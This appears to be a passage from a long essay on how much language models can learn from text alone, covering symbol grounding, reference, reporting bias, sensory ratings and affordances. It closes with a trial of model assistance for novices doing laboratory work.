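The small experiments partly support this. Models learned the map of Manhattan far better from random walks than from shortest paths. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in Othello, where a network trained on random games scored 0.98 on the test of whether different openings lead to the same board, and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain little evidence about what the rules allow. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes a theoretical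 result by Kawata and colleagues that a transformer learns a shortcut based on a token's position unless its training data is diverse enough. The change is sharp, and above that threshold the transformer learns to look up information by content, which also works on new kinds of input.

The chess results fit this pattern less well. Balogh and Jelasity trained one network on 500,000 high-quality games and another on 500,000 random games. Against a random opponent, the first made illegal moves in 82 percent of games and the second in 95 percent.

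Text can also cover many subjects without covering each one in varied ways. Random walks helped because they reached corners from unusual directions and made pointless turns. The web covers an enormous number of subjects, but on many of them people mostly describe the usual way of doing things, so the text is more like a collection of shortest paths than of random walks.

Tests of large models are fewer and less precise, because researchers usually cannot inspect or retrain the strongest ones. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. They then gave the models two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether a further statement could be true. GPT-4 answered consistently in only 21 percent of cases, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110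 billion weights, did so in 53 percent. One disagreement in five questions counted as a failure, so GPT-4 may have been consistent on about 73 percent of single questions, which is still poor for a model that had solved those puzzles.

The 2025 paper includes a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet around a sun, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, but anyone who guessed that they were inversely proportional to the square of the distance could have calculated the others. Most of the models' answers were poor. Some errors may be arithmetical, since the models had to write out hundreds of values, but they seem not to have recognized that Newton's law applied, though they can state it easily.

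*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to fall back on real-world physics when a problem called for reasoning from unfamiliar principles. This result describes post-trained models, because the base version of Llama 3.1 405B could not follow the instructions well enough to be included.

All these models are more than a year old, and current ones are far better at long calculations, so I expect higher scores today. *From Word to World* (2025) also gives some direct evidence that scale helps. It trained language models to predict what happens next in simulated environments described in text. Accuracy improved with more data and larger models, and it held up when the layout of a house or the types of room changed. The models needed much more data in the more open-ended environments. In one that involved using software tools, accuracy was still rising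 after 160,000 recorded sequences of actions.

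## How much can words teach about things never seen, heard or felt?

A list of symbols can exactly record a move in Othello, a turn at a street corner or the position of a planet, but not the taste of chocolate. People learn that taste by eating chocolate, and when they write about it, they mostly compare it with other tastes or say how much they enjoyed it. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) describes asking university students what the word "red" means. They answer that it is a color, or mention wavelengths and the cells of the eye, but small children can point to red things without knowing any of this.

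The dispute over whether a system that receives only text can know what "red" means is older than language models. It mixes two issues. One is reference, the relation that makes the word "Paris" stand for Paris. The other is usable knowledge, such as knowing that a banana is closer in color to a lemon than to a plum. Either can exist without the other. A person can refer to beech trees without being able to recognize one, and a program with a good table of colors could answer questions about bananas even if its words referred to nothing.

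### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad compared a computer program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more strings. Unless she has some way to connect the characters to things, she never learns what they stand for. Programs of that period stored knowledge as symbols with arbitrary shapes. Replacing every "dog" with "X17" would not have changed how a program worked, and the symbols had meaning only for the people who read the output.

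Harnad proposed a solution in which some symbols would connect to records of how objects appear to a system's sensors, and to the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. Neural networks could learn these connections, and the system could then build further words from the grounded ones. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes a conversation with GPT-4, he distinguishes direct grounding, through sensing and moving, from indirect grounding, through words. He also distinguishes two versions of Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. A chatbot can attempt only the version that tests language, because the other also requires a robot that can do what people do with the things they talk about.

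Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on neighboring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that the octopus cannot learn this relation from the signals alone.

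They also predicted that the octopus would eventually be exposed. If a castaway asked how to build a catapult for coconuts, the octopus could not give a useful answer because it would not know what coconuts are like. This prediction now looks weak, because language models often give plausible answers to such questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. In their version of the story, the castaways may never notice the change. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, describe a harder test, in which the octopus has to decide which of several objects is a coconut. Its skill with the word "coconut" does not help, because it has learned only how the word relates to other words.

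### Meaning as a network of relations

Piantadosi and Hill nevertheless reject Bender and Koller's conclusion, because they deny that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. People can think about justice, an accordion the size of an aphid or a perpetual motion machine, although none of these terms refers to an object. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people used both names before anyone knew this, so the names must have differed in meaning.

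Their main example is the postage stamp. Most stamps are small pieces of paper, but a country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages, and people would still understand what they were. Nobody learned the word by encountering every possible stamp. Roughly, a stamp is something a person pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. "Stamp" therefore gets its meaning partly from "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and when credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory.

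If the theory is right, a model that learns how words are related has learned a large part of what they mean. Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that text is good evidence about these relations because people's concepts helped produce it, just as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity because gravity produced them. This comparison is less encouraging now, because a network that Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained on orbits predicted them almost perfectly without learning the law of gravitation. A model can therefore fail to learn a cause even when its training data contains evidence of it.

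Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that models have all of a word's meaning. They treat reference as an optional part of meaning that matters for only some concepts, and accept that the octopus is missing other parts, including what a coconut looks like. They think it still has a concept of a coconut, though a less complete one, just as people had a concept of water long before they knew its chemical formula.

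Relations between words don't fully determine what the words refer to. In an exact mirror image of our world, including its physical laws, people's hearts would be on the other side, and most people would write with the other hand. If they called that side "left" and that hand "right", they would write exactly the same sentences as we do, so no amount of their text or ours could show which side is left. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the general objection that many networks of concepts are consistent, so something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world.

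A few examples can sometimes supply what text leaves out. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed language models small grids made of text characters, with some positions labeled "left", "right", "north" and so on. GPT-3, the largest model, could then name positions in new grids, even when the whole grid had been rotated, but smaller models could not. GPT-3 also did well when it was given the numerical codes of some colors and asked for the codes of others. It seems to have already learned how directions relate to one another, and how colors do, and to have needed the examples only to match those relations to grid positions and color codes. The color result is less convincing than the result with rotated grids, because many web pages list the names of colors next to their codes.

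### Reference through other people

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that reference matters, but argue that text can provide it. They also think Harnad's solution is incomplete, because connecting the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog only connects one representation to another, and doesn't explain what makes the image represent dogs. They imagine an implant that records everything a person perceives and does. A network trained on millions of these recordings would connect words to sights, sounds and movements in great detail, but it would have no more direct contact with the world than a language model has, because all its data would be secondhand.

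On one account, an internal state must meet two conditions to refer to something. It must carry information about the thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have favored the state because it carries that information. The second condition makes error possible. For example, a neuron that evolved to detect edges is in error if it fires when no edge is there. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be in error because it wasn't selected for carrying that information.

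Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models meet the first condition because people who perceive and act in the world wrote the training text. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others say or write, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training in their 2023 paper. When developers reward a model for true answers, they favor internal states that help it match the facts. The case for pretraining is weaker because it rewards only predicting the right next token. In a later blog post, they suggest that pretraining may sometimes be enough, for example when a network learns to track a game board because the board determines which moves are legal.

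Both routes have difficulties. Pretraining can favor a state that helps a model repeat the myth about the Great Wall of China, and the people who grade answers during post-training can reward only what they believe to be true. In the comments below the blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann raises a more basic objection, that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it and a longer causal chain changes nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that they make no claim about understanding. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, makes a comparison that is harder to dismiss. The internal states of a simple industrial controller also exist because they guide successful behavior, so the account may imply that too many machines refer to things. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the right kind of grounding to ask about, but considers the problem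 unsolved.

Another argument that models' words can refer to things depends less on the details of training. People can refer to the mathematician Peano, or to the Andromeda galaxy, because they belong to a community that has long used these names. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that models may inherit reference from the same community. But if reference is this easy to inherit, it reveals little about what a model knows. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even n-gram models, which choose each word by looking up what usually follows the previous few, produce meaningful text, yet such models can't be relied on for practical advice.

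### What a learner can prove from text alone

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied mathematically what a learner could recover from assertions, which are passages that give indirect evidence about meaning. A line in a computer program may assert, for example, that "2 + 2" equals "4". The learner never finds out what the number four is, but to succeed it only has to represent expressions in a way that preserves relations between their meanings, for instance by giving the same representation to all expressions with the same value. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation.

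If every expression has a fixed value, emulation is possible. The learner can go through all expressions in a set order and represent each one by the first expression equal to it. If "4" comes first in that order, then "2 + 2" and "3 + 1" both become "4". The method fails when an expression's value depends on its context, as with "x" in a program or "she" in a story. Two expressions may have the same value in every context the learner has checked but differ in the next. Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation can then become uncomputable, meaning no program could do it correctly in every case.

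This limit applies to perfect emulation. A model that is right in nearly every context people write about would fail this standard but could still be very useful. Natural language also differs from the formal languages in the proof, as Merrill and colleagues discuss.

Harnad's dictionary, the main part of the octopus story, and the replies based on causal chains and linguistic communities are all about reference. Piantadosi and Hill, and Merrill and colleagues, focus on relations between expressions. Only the predictions about catapults and coconuts are directly about usable knowledge. A model can refer to uranium and still be wrong about its color, if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, and a model without grounding might still explain correctly how to build a catapult, even if Harnad is right. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of language-processing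 researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial way. More argument may not change that proportion much, but experiments can measure what models learn from text about appearance and sensation.

### What people born blind know about appearance

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare language to a shared codebook. A word works like an entry number, and the listener's own memory supplies the content. Text contains the numbers and shows how the entries are related, but the sights and tastes are in the reader's memory. This content varies even among speakers of the same language. One study they cite found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people.

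Language also conveys information much more slowly than sight. Xie and Alanwar give a rate of about 39 bits per second for human speech, measured in 17 languages, and roughly 10 million bits per second for what the eye sends to the brain. At those rates, a person would have to talk continuously for more than 29 years to transmit as many bits as the eye sends in an hour. The ratio does not show how much knowledge is lost, because much of what the eye sends is of no lasting interest. To find that out, one can ask people who have learned about the visible world without seeing it.

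In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 people who had been blind from birth with two groups of sighted people. The participants ranked animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and color, and picked the animal in a set whose shape differed most from the others. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed on everything except color.

Blind participants' answers suggested that they worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, they tended to give bats the skin texture of mammals and the shape of birds. This reasoning works much less well for color, since close relatives such as polar bears and black bears can differ in color, and color was the feature on which blind and sighted participants disagreed most. If blind participants had been remembering what others told them, for instance that elephants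 are gray, they should have known color best, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to describe.

In 2021, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas to be more alike in color than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants understood how color works, including why some things have a standard color, but did not know the colors of some particular things.

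These results show that people can learn a lot about appearance without seeing, partly by inference. They are only a rough guide to language models, because a blind person has touched fur and feathers and can compare the height of a horse with their own. A text-only model has never touched anything, but it has far more text to learn from. According to Xie and Alanwar, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by age 20, compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a large model. A model might therefore do better than blind people on color, which depends on remembering many separate facts, and worse on texture, which blind people can feel.

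### Predicting sensory ratings from word patterns

Psychologists often measure how closely words are connected with the senses and the body by asking people to rate them. For the Lancaster norms, a widely used collection of these ratings, 3,500 people rated almost 40,000 English words on eleven scales from 0 to 5. Six scales cover perception: sight, hearing, taste, smell, touch and interoception (the sense of what is happening inside the body). The other five cover movements of different parts of the body, such as the hand and arm.

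For *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected similar ratings for Mandarin and tested how much of the information in them was available from text. They used static word vectors, the lists of numbers that Barenholtz used to recover geography, because these are built from text alone, with no hidden image data. They trained a simple linear model to convert the vectors into ratings, then tested it on words left out of its training. The table shows the results for two of the 2,859 words.

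| Scale | "Breakfast", people | "Breakfast", predicted | "Longing", people | "Longing", predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 3.60 | 3.26 | 1.45 | 2.10 |
| Taste | 4.50 | 3.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Smell | 3.90 | 2.31 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Inside the body | 2.95 | 2.37 | 4.15 | 3.61 |
| Hand or arm | 2.65 | 1.90 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Leg or foot | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The predictions correctly link breakfast to taste and smell, and longing to sensations inside the body, but they underestimate the strongest associations. Chen and colleagues compared how the predictions and people ranked all the words, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Scores ranged from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight, with an average of 0.62. The new human ratings also had an average correlation of 0.62 with an earlier set of Chinese ratings. The two averages come from different sets of words,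 but they suggest that a score of 1 is not a realistic target.

The low score for taste may exaggerate how little text conveys about it. More than 80 percent of the words had a taste rating below 1, and the ranking of words that have almost nothing to do with taste is mostly noise. *Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026) found the opposite pattern in English, with the smallest prediction errors for taste and smell and the largest for sight and hearing. It measured the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, which is small when most ratings are near zero and the model predicts values near zero. The different measures can explain the conflict, so neither study shows that text generally conveys taste better or worse than sight.

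Gupta and colleagues' best networks reduced the average squared error by about 43 percent compared with predicting the average rating for every word. The researchers then used the method to predict which sense invented words would suggest, such as hearing for "crilollering". When 281 students chose among such words, their choices correlated with the predictions on 6 of the 11 scales, most strongly for interoception and hearing. The other five scales, which covered touch, smell, and movements of the foot, head and mouth, showed no reliable relationship. A word's spelling therefore carries some information about the senses, even without a description of what the word stands for.

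Such ratings measure how strongly people connect a word with a sense, not what the sensation is like. Someone who had never tasted anything could still rate "breakfast" highly for taste after reading a few recipes.

Judgments of similarity are more informative. Raja Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT models written descriptions of pairs of colors, pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes or musical timbres, and asked them to rate how similar each pair was. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six cases. The researchers could reconstruct the color wheel from the models' ratings, as well as the spiral that represents musical pitch, in which notes an octave apart are close together. Models evidently learn more from text than which sense goes with which word. Still, the color wheel and the octave are standard textbook topics, and a model can calculate part of the answer when a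 description contains a number, such as the frequency of a note.

### Asking the models directly

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues asked language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate about 4,400 words themselves. They compared the answers with the Lancaster norms and with the Glasgow norms, for which 829 people rated qualities such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to imagine. The models were most similar to people on these more abstract qualities, less similar on the sensory scales, and least similar on the scales for movement. (Models that had also learned from images did better on scales related to vision.)

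The two studies tested different things, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the Chinese results, in which even the movement ratings were easier to predict than taste. Chen and colleagues used thousands of human ratings to train a program to find the relevant information in word vectors. Xu and colleagues asked the models for an answer, as a user would. A model may not use information that is available in the patterns of words, just as Lepori's models represented a grid but could not use it to follow a rule. A model may also interpret the rating scale differently from people. Together, the results suggest that text contains a fair amount of information about which words involve the hands or feet, and that the assistants of 2023 were poor at reporting it.

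A model that matches movement ratings poorly may still handle words for movement well. LMU's *AI* (2025), a university profile of the computational linguist Philipp Wicke, describes his tests of how models interpret metaphors. GPT-3 did better with familiar metaphors based on bodily verbs such as "run" and "fall" than with those based on "think" or "exist". One explanation is that people use bodily words in so many ways that text provides plenty of evidence about them. The advantage appeared only in models with more than about a billion weights, and models still had difficulty with new metaphors such as "time devoured her memories". GPT-3 and the models in Xu's study are old by 2026 standards, so their exact scores are weak evidence about current models.

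### The color of bananas

Text can give the wrong impression even of a property that is easy to put into words. Writers tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows, which is called reporting bias. People who buy yellow bananas usually just write "bananas", but they are more likely to mention the color if the bananas are green and unripe, or brown and only good for baking. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 bananas mentioned in text.

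| Actual color | Bananas | Chance that the writer mentions the color | Mentions | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 900 | 2% | 18 | 30% |
| Green | 80 | 40% | 32 | 53% |
| Brown | 20 | 50% | 10 | 17% |

A program that counted color words before "banana" would conclude that most bananas are green. In general, if π(c) is the true share of things with color c, and m(c) is the chance that a writer mentions that color when it applies, then

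share of mentions of c = π(c) m(c) / Σ π(k) m(k)

where the sum runs over all the colors k. If the chances of mentioning each color were known, one could divide them out and recover the true shares: 18 mentions of yellow at 2 percent each imply 900 yellow bananas. The counts alone do not show whether green bananas are common or merely worth mentioning.

In 2013, when researchers were trying to collect common sense from the web by counting statements, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme pointed out that people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. People write about murders far more often than their real frequency would justify, and hardly ever write that someone breathed. This may also contribute to blind people's uncertainty about the color of bananas, since sighted people have little reason to tell anyone that a banana is yellow.

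Early language models had the same weakness. In 2021, Cory Paik and colleagues asked people what colors 521 common objects usually are. Language models' predictions were closer to how often text paired each object with each color than to people's answers. In 2020, Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi had found that language models were better than simple counts of text at estimating the likelihood of ordinary events that are rarely mentioned. But the models also overestimated the likelihood of very rare events, sometimes by more than the counts did.

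A language model can do better than a counting program because it uses the rest of the sentence. It may be right to give "green" a higher probability than "yellow" before the word "banana" in a story, but after "Ripe bananas are usually" it lowers its loss by predicting "yellow". A children's book may state the usual color, and other sentences imply it, for example by describing a raincoat as banana-yellow or telling cooks to wait until the green has gone from the skin. These sentences are rare, but a larger network can learn more of them, and it can also distinguish a text about one unusual banana from a text about bananas in general.

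Some evidence suggests that larger models learn more about appearance from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study by Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, who compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 networks trained only on images. A simple linear conversion could match many of the text models' representations with those of the image networks, and the match improved as the text models became larger. This improvement would be unexpected if text taught models only about unusual cases.

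The correction is only partial because it depends on someone having stated the usual case. Many people have done so for bananas, but they are much less likely to have described how far a ripe banana's skin gives under a thumb, or how this differs from a banana that will be ripe tomorrow. Writers seldom mention either the usual case or the exceptions, so a larger model has few sentences from which to learn the difference.

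## What does text leave out about handling objects?

Any reader understands the sentence "She picked up the full mug", but it leaves out at least five things that a person has to settle to pick one up.

| What the body has to settle | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Width of the grip | The size and shape of the mug, and whether it has a handle |
| Force | How heavy and how slippery the mug is |
| Angle | How full it is |
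| Speed | How close the coffee is to the rim |
| Correction | How fast the mug starts to slip, and how soon the fingers feel it |

Suppose the mug and its coffee weigh 650 grams, and she holds it with her thumb on one side and her fingers on the other. Friction has to support the weight, so each side must press with a force of at least

F = m(g + a) / 2μ

where m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, a is the upward acceleration of the lift, and μ measures how well skin and mug grip each other. If μ is 0.5 and she lifts very slowly, 6.4 newtons on each side is enough. If the mug is wet and μ drops to 0.25, she needs 12.8. Moving sideways is risky too, because it tilts the surface of the coffee. If the mug is 8 centimeters across and the coffee is half a centimeter below the rim, a steady sideways acceleration of about 1.2 meters per second squared will spill it.

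People adjust their grip without calculating. In 1984 the physiologists Roland Johansson and Göran Westling found that people grip an object only a little harder than they need to. When the object starts to slip, their grip tightens in less than a tenth of a second, sooner than they could decide to do it.

Knowing that a person can lift a mug with one hand, knowing the steps, and being able to lift it without spilling are three different things. The steps include taking the handle, keeping the mug level and raising it slowly. Someone with a broken wrist may know these steps perfectly but be unable to follow them, and a small child may lift the mug well without being able to explain how.

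### Skills that people cannot explain

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote. In one of his examples, a cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers toward that side. For a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner stay upright.

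Skilled people may not notice what they are doing. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes an old observation from philosophy that people barely notice a tool while using it fluently, and think about it as an object with parts only when something goes wrong. If so, writers have more to say about a mug that slips than about one they hold securely, which adds to the reporting bias that already affects what text says about the color of bananas.

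In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless, despite being very complex, because evolution has been improving them for a very long time. Abstract reasoning is recent, and he thought people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

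A shortage of data could also cause much of the paradox today. Language models learn from text, and people write out their reasoning about algebra but not how they hold a mug. As Dubois estimated, data that link an action to its physical result are far scarcer than text. If this shortage is the main cause, recording more actions should help a great deal. Both explanations could be true, but if Moravec's is the main one, physical skill would remain difficult even with plenty of data.

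### Affordances

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a particular body. For example, a person can lift a mug. Kennington traces the term to the psychologist James Gibson, who argued in the 1960s that people see what they can do with an object as well as its shape and color.

*Towards a logic of affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) defines an affordance as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment. In one of its examples, a pedestrian can cross a road safely if the gap between two cars is longer than the time she needs to cross. A gap long enough for a runner may therefore be too short for someone on crutches. Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, point out that an adult can use a chair for protection against a snarling dog, but a child too small to lift the chair can't.

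Writers seldom say what kind of body is handling an object, because they assume their readers have similar bodies. They do mention ordinary uses, such as sitting on chairs and sweeping with brooms, and Kennington attributes most of what language models learn about affordances to such mentions. To find out whether a model has learned anything more general, researchers have to test it on uses that people rarely or never write about.

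### Drying your feet with a shirt

Glenberg and Robertson designed a test of this kind long before current language models existed, using 18 short scenarios with three endings each. In one, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his towel, his shirt or his glasses. The researchers chose the unusual but usable object (here, the shirt) and the useless one (the glasses) so that Latent Semantic Analysis, an early computer model based on word vectors, could not tell them apart.

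They then asked 24 students to rate how much sense each ending made, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). The table shows averages over all the scenarios. The ratings come from the students who judged sense first. The word-association score is near 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words used in the same way.

| Ending | Example | Word association | How sensible people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
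| Usual object | Towel | 0.25 | 6.10 |
| Unusual object that works | Shirt | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Object that does not work | Glasses | 0.06 | 1.31 |

The students clearly distinguished shirts from glasses, although the computer model scored them the same. A further experiment used the same objects in both roles, in case the useless objects had simply sounded odder. For example, a ceiling tile made sense when Kate reached up with a broom to remove some gum, but not when she got down on her hands and knees to scrape off beer stains. People again found it easy to tell which sentences made sense.

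Glenberg and Robertson concluded that people understand such sentences by working out what a body can do with the objects and whether those actions fit together. This explains why a small change can make a nonsensical sentence sensible. For example, Erik can dry his feet with his glasses if they are a clown's pair carved out of sponge.

In *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with three language models trained only on text. They measured the probability each model assigned to the object, which should be lower for glasses than for a shirt. The difference was reliable for GPT-3 but not for BERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller. GPT-3 had therefore learned something from text alone about uses that probably never appeared in its training data.

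GPT-3 was still far from matching people. The researchers collected new ratings from 123 students, each of whom saw only one ending per scenario and so could not compare endings. Whether the object would work accounted for 34 percent of the variation in these ratings, while the probability GPT-3 gave the ending accounted for 13 percent.

The missing knowledge may come from having a body, as Glenberg believes. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), a workshop report, describes his hypothesis that people mentally simulate a situation using their experience of sensing and moving. But Jones and colleagues note that a lack of deliberate reasoning or too little training could also explain their results. Surprise is also a rough measure. A model may give "shirt" a low probability because people seldom write about drying their feet with one, even if it represents the action as possible.

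Asking direct questions avoids that problem. In an article for The Conversation, Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones describe asking GPT-3 whether a paper map or a stone would be better for fanning the coals of a barbecue. Most people pick the map at once, but GPT-3 picked the stone. It also preferred a hairpin to a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun to a sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair. GPT-4 answered all three correctly, although it thought that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a light bulb with its bottom cut off. (Turned upside down, the bulb is a bowl.)

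These results are now out of date. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3, but it was larger and had also learned from images, so its improvement does not show what more text alone would have achieved.

### Newer models and unfamiliar uses

*Global PIQA* (2025) tested common sense about everyday objects in more than 100 languages and found that leading models did well overall. But when the researchers translated the same questions into 131 language varieties, accuracy differed between languages by up to 68 percent. The correct answers were the same in every language, so a model's practical knowledge seems to depend heavily on the language of the question. Some of the difference may arise because models do not understand the questions in languages with little written text.

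Asking about unusual uses of objects no longer reliably reveals gaps in a model's knowledge either. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote new problems in which people and models chose a substitute for a missing tool, such as a table tennis racket for digging a hole. GPT-4o matched the human participants when it reasoned step by step, while the older GPT-3.5 did much worse. Because the problems were new, GPT-4o cannot have memorized the answers, though it may have read about similar substitutions.

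Knowing an object's name still makes such problems easier, because a model that receives the word "knife" can recall that knives cut without considering why. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore hid the name. In each game, the model received a list of eight possible uses, only one of which was correct for the hidden object. It could ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about physical properties, such as whether the object was rigid or had a sharp edge, and then had to pick the use.

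Fifteen models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were tested, and the best was right in 45.9 percent of games. Guessing would be right in 12.5 percent, and people scored about 20 points higher than the best model. The models had difficulty partly because they kept asking questions that barely narrowed the list. A simple program that always asked the question expected to narrow the list most was right in 51.2 percent of games. The test therefore measures skill at choosing questions as well as knowledge of affordances.

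*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) contains 14,000 problems, each describing a household task and a set of objects, with the properties of every part. The model has to choose an object and the part of it to use, such as the tip of a key to open a sealed box. On average, ten models chose the expected object 51 percent of the time, but chose both the expected object and the expected part only 19 percent of the time. They did better when the use was more common.

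The low score is hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 generated the objects, problems and expected answers, but when it took the test, it chose the expected object and part in only 18 percent of cases. Many problems may have more than one good answer.

*Beyond APIs* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models that accept images a harder test of knowing the steps. Each model was given a picture of a workshop, kitchen or similar place containing about nine tools, along with an instruction such as preparing a wooden shelf, and had to list the tools needed in the right order. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got the whole list right in 21 percent of cases. Its success rate was 34.5 percent when the job needed two tools and 0.5 percent when it needed six or more.

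A human annotator got 38 percent right overall, and 75 percent on jobs they knew very well. People, too, know the steps mainly for work they have some experience with. The real gap between the model and the annotator may be larger than the measured one, because Gemini models helped write the problems and check the answers.

Several of the models tested also learned from images, so these tests do not isolate what models learned from text. The tests also predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. All of the tests require answers in words, so a model could get full marks without showing that it, or anyone following its advice, could physically do the task.

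### Does written help improve hands-on work?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether advice from language models helps people do practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks and received no instruction except on safety.

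Four of the people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Experts had expected about 27 percent, and experienced forecasters about 12 percent.

The models may have failed because laboratory skill is tacit, and some evidence fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model, perhaps because a video shows how to move one's hands. The group with language models also came to see them as less useful as the weeks passed.

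However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish.

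The models sometimes gave wrong information, which is a failure of ordinary factual knowledge. Novices may not have known what to ask or which answers to distrust. On the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did no better. The results on that task also fit poorly with the tacit-knowledge explanation. The researchers expected it to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without language models succeeded.

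Both groups in the trial could read and watch anything on the web, so the trial measured what a language model adds to those sources. It did not compare written help with no written help. The newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were available only in the trial's last weeks, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### How much of a skill can people write down?

Some physical skills can probably be written down, contrary to the strongest version of Polanyi's idea. A repair manual may specify that a bolt should be tightened to 25 newton-meters, and a mechanic can set a torque wrench to click when she gets there. The number replaces a feel for bolts that once took years to acquire, but only because the wrench measures the torque for her.

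The formula for gripping a mug has the same limitation. Any physics textbook contains the principles behind it, and a language model can explain them, but somebody has to find out how heavy and slippery the particular mug is. A short computer program can even include an instruction to squeeze harder if a sensor detects slipping. The program is text, and it might hold the mug well on a machine with a suitable sensor and motor.

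The sociologist Harry Collins argued that people cannot use Polanyi's cycling rule mainly because they can't calculate fast enough. If a bicycle fell over much more slowly, as it might in very weak gravity, a rider could follow written instructions for staying upright. On this view, the skill is tacit partly because human brains are slow, and a computer with the right sensors would not have that limit.

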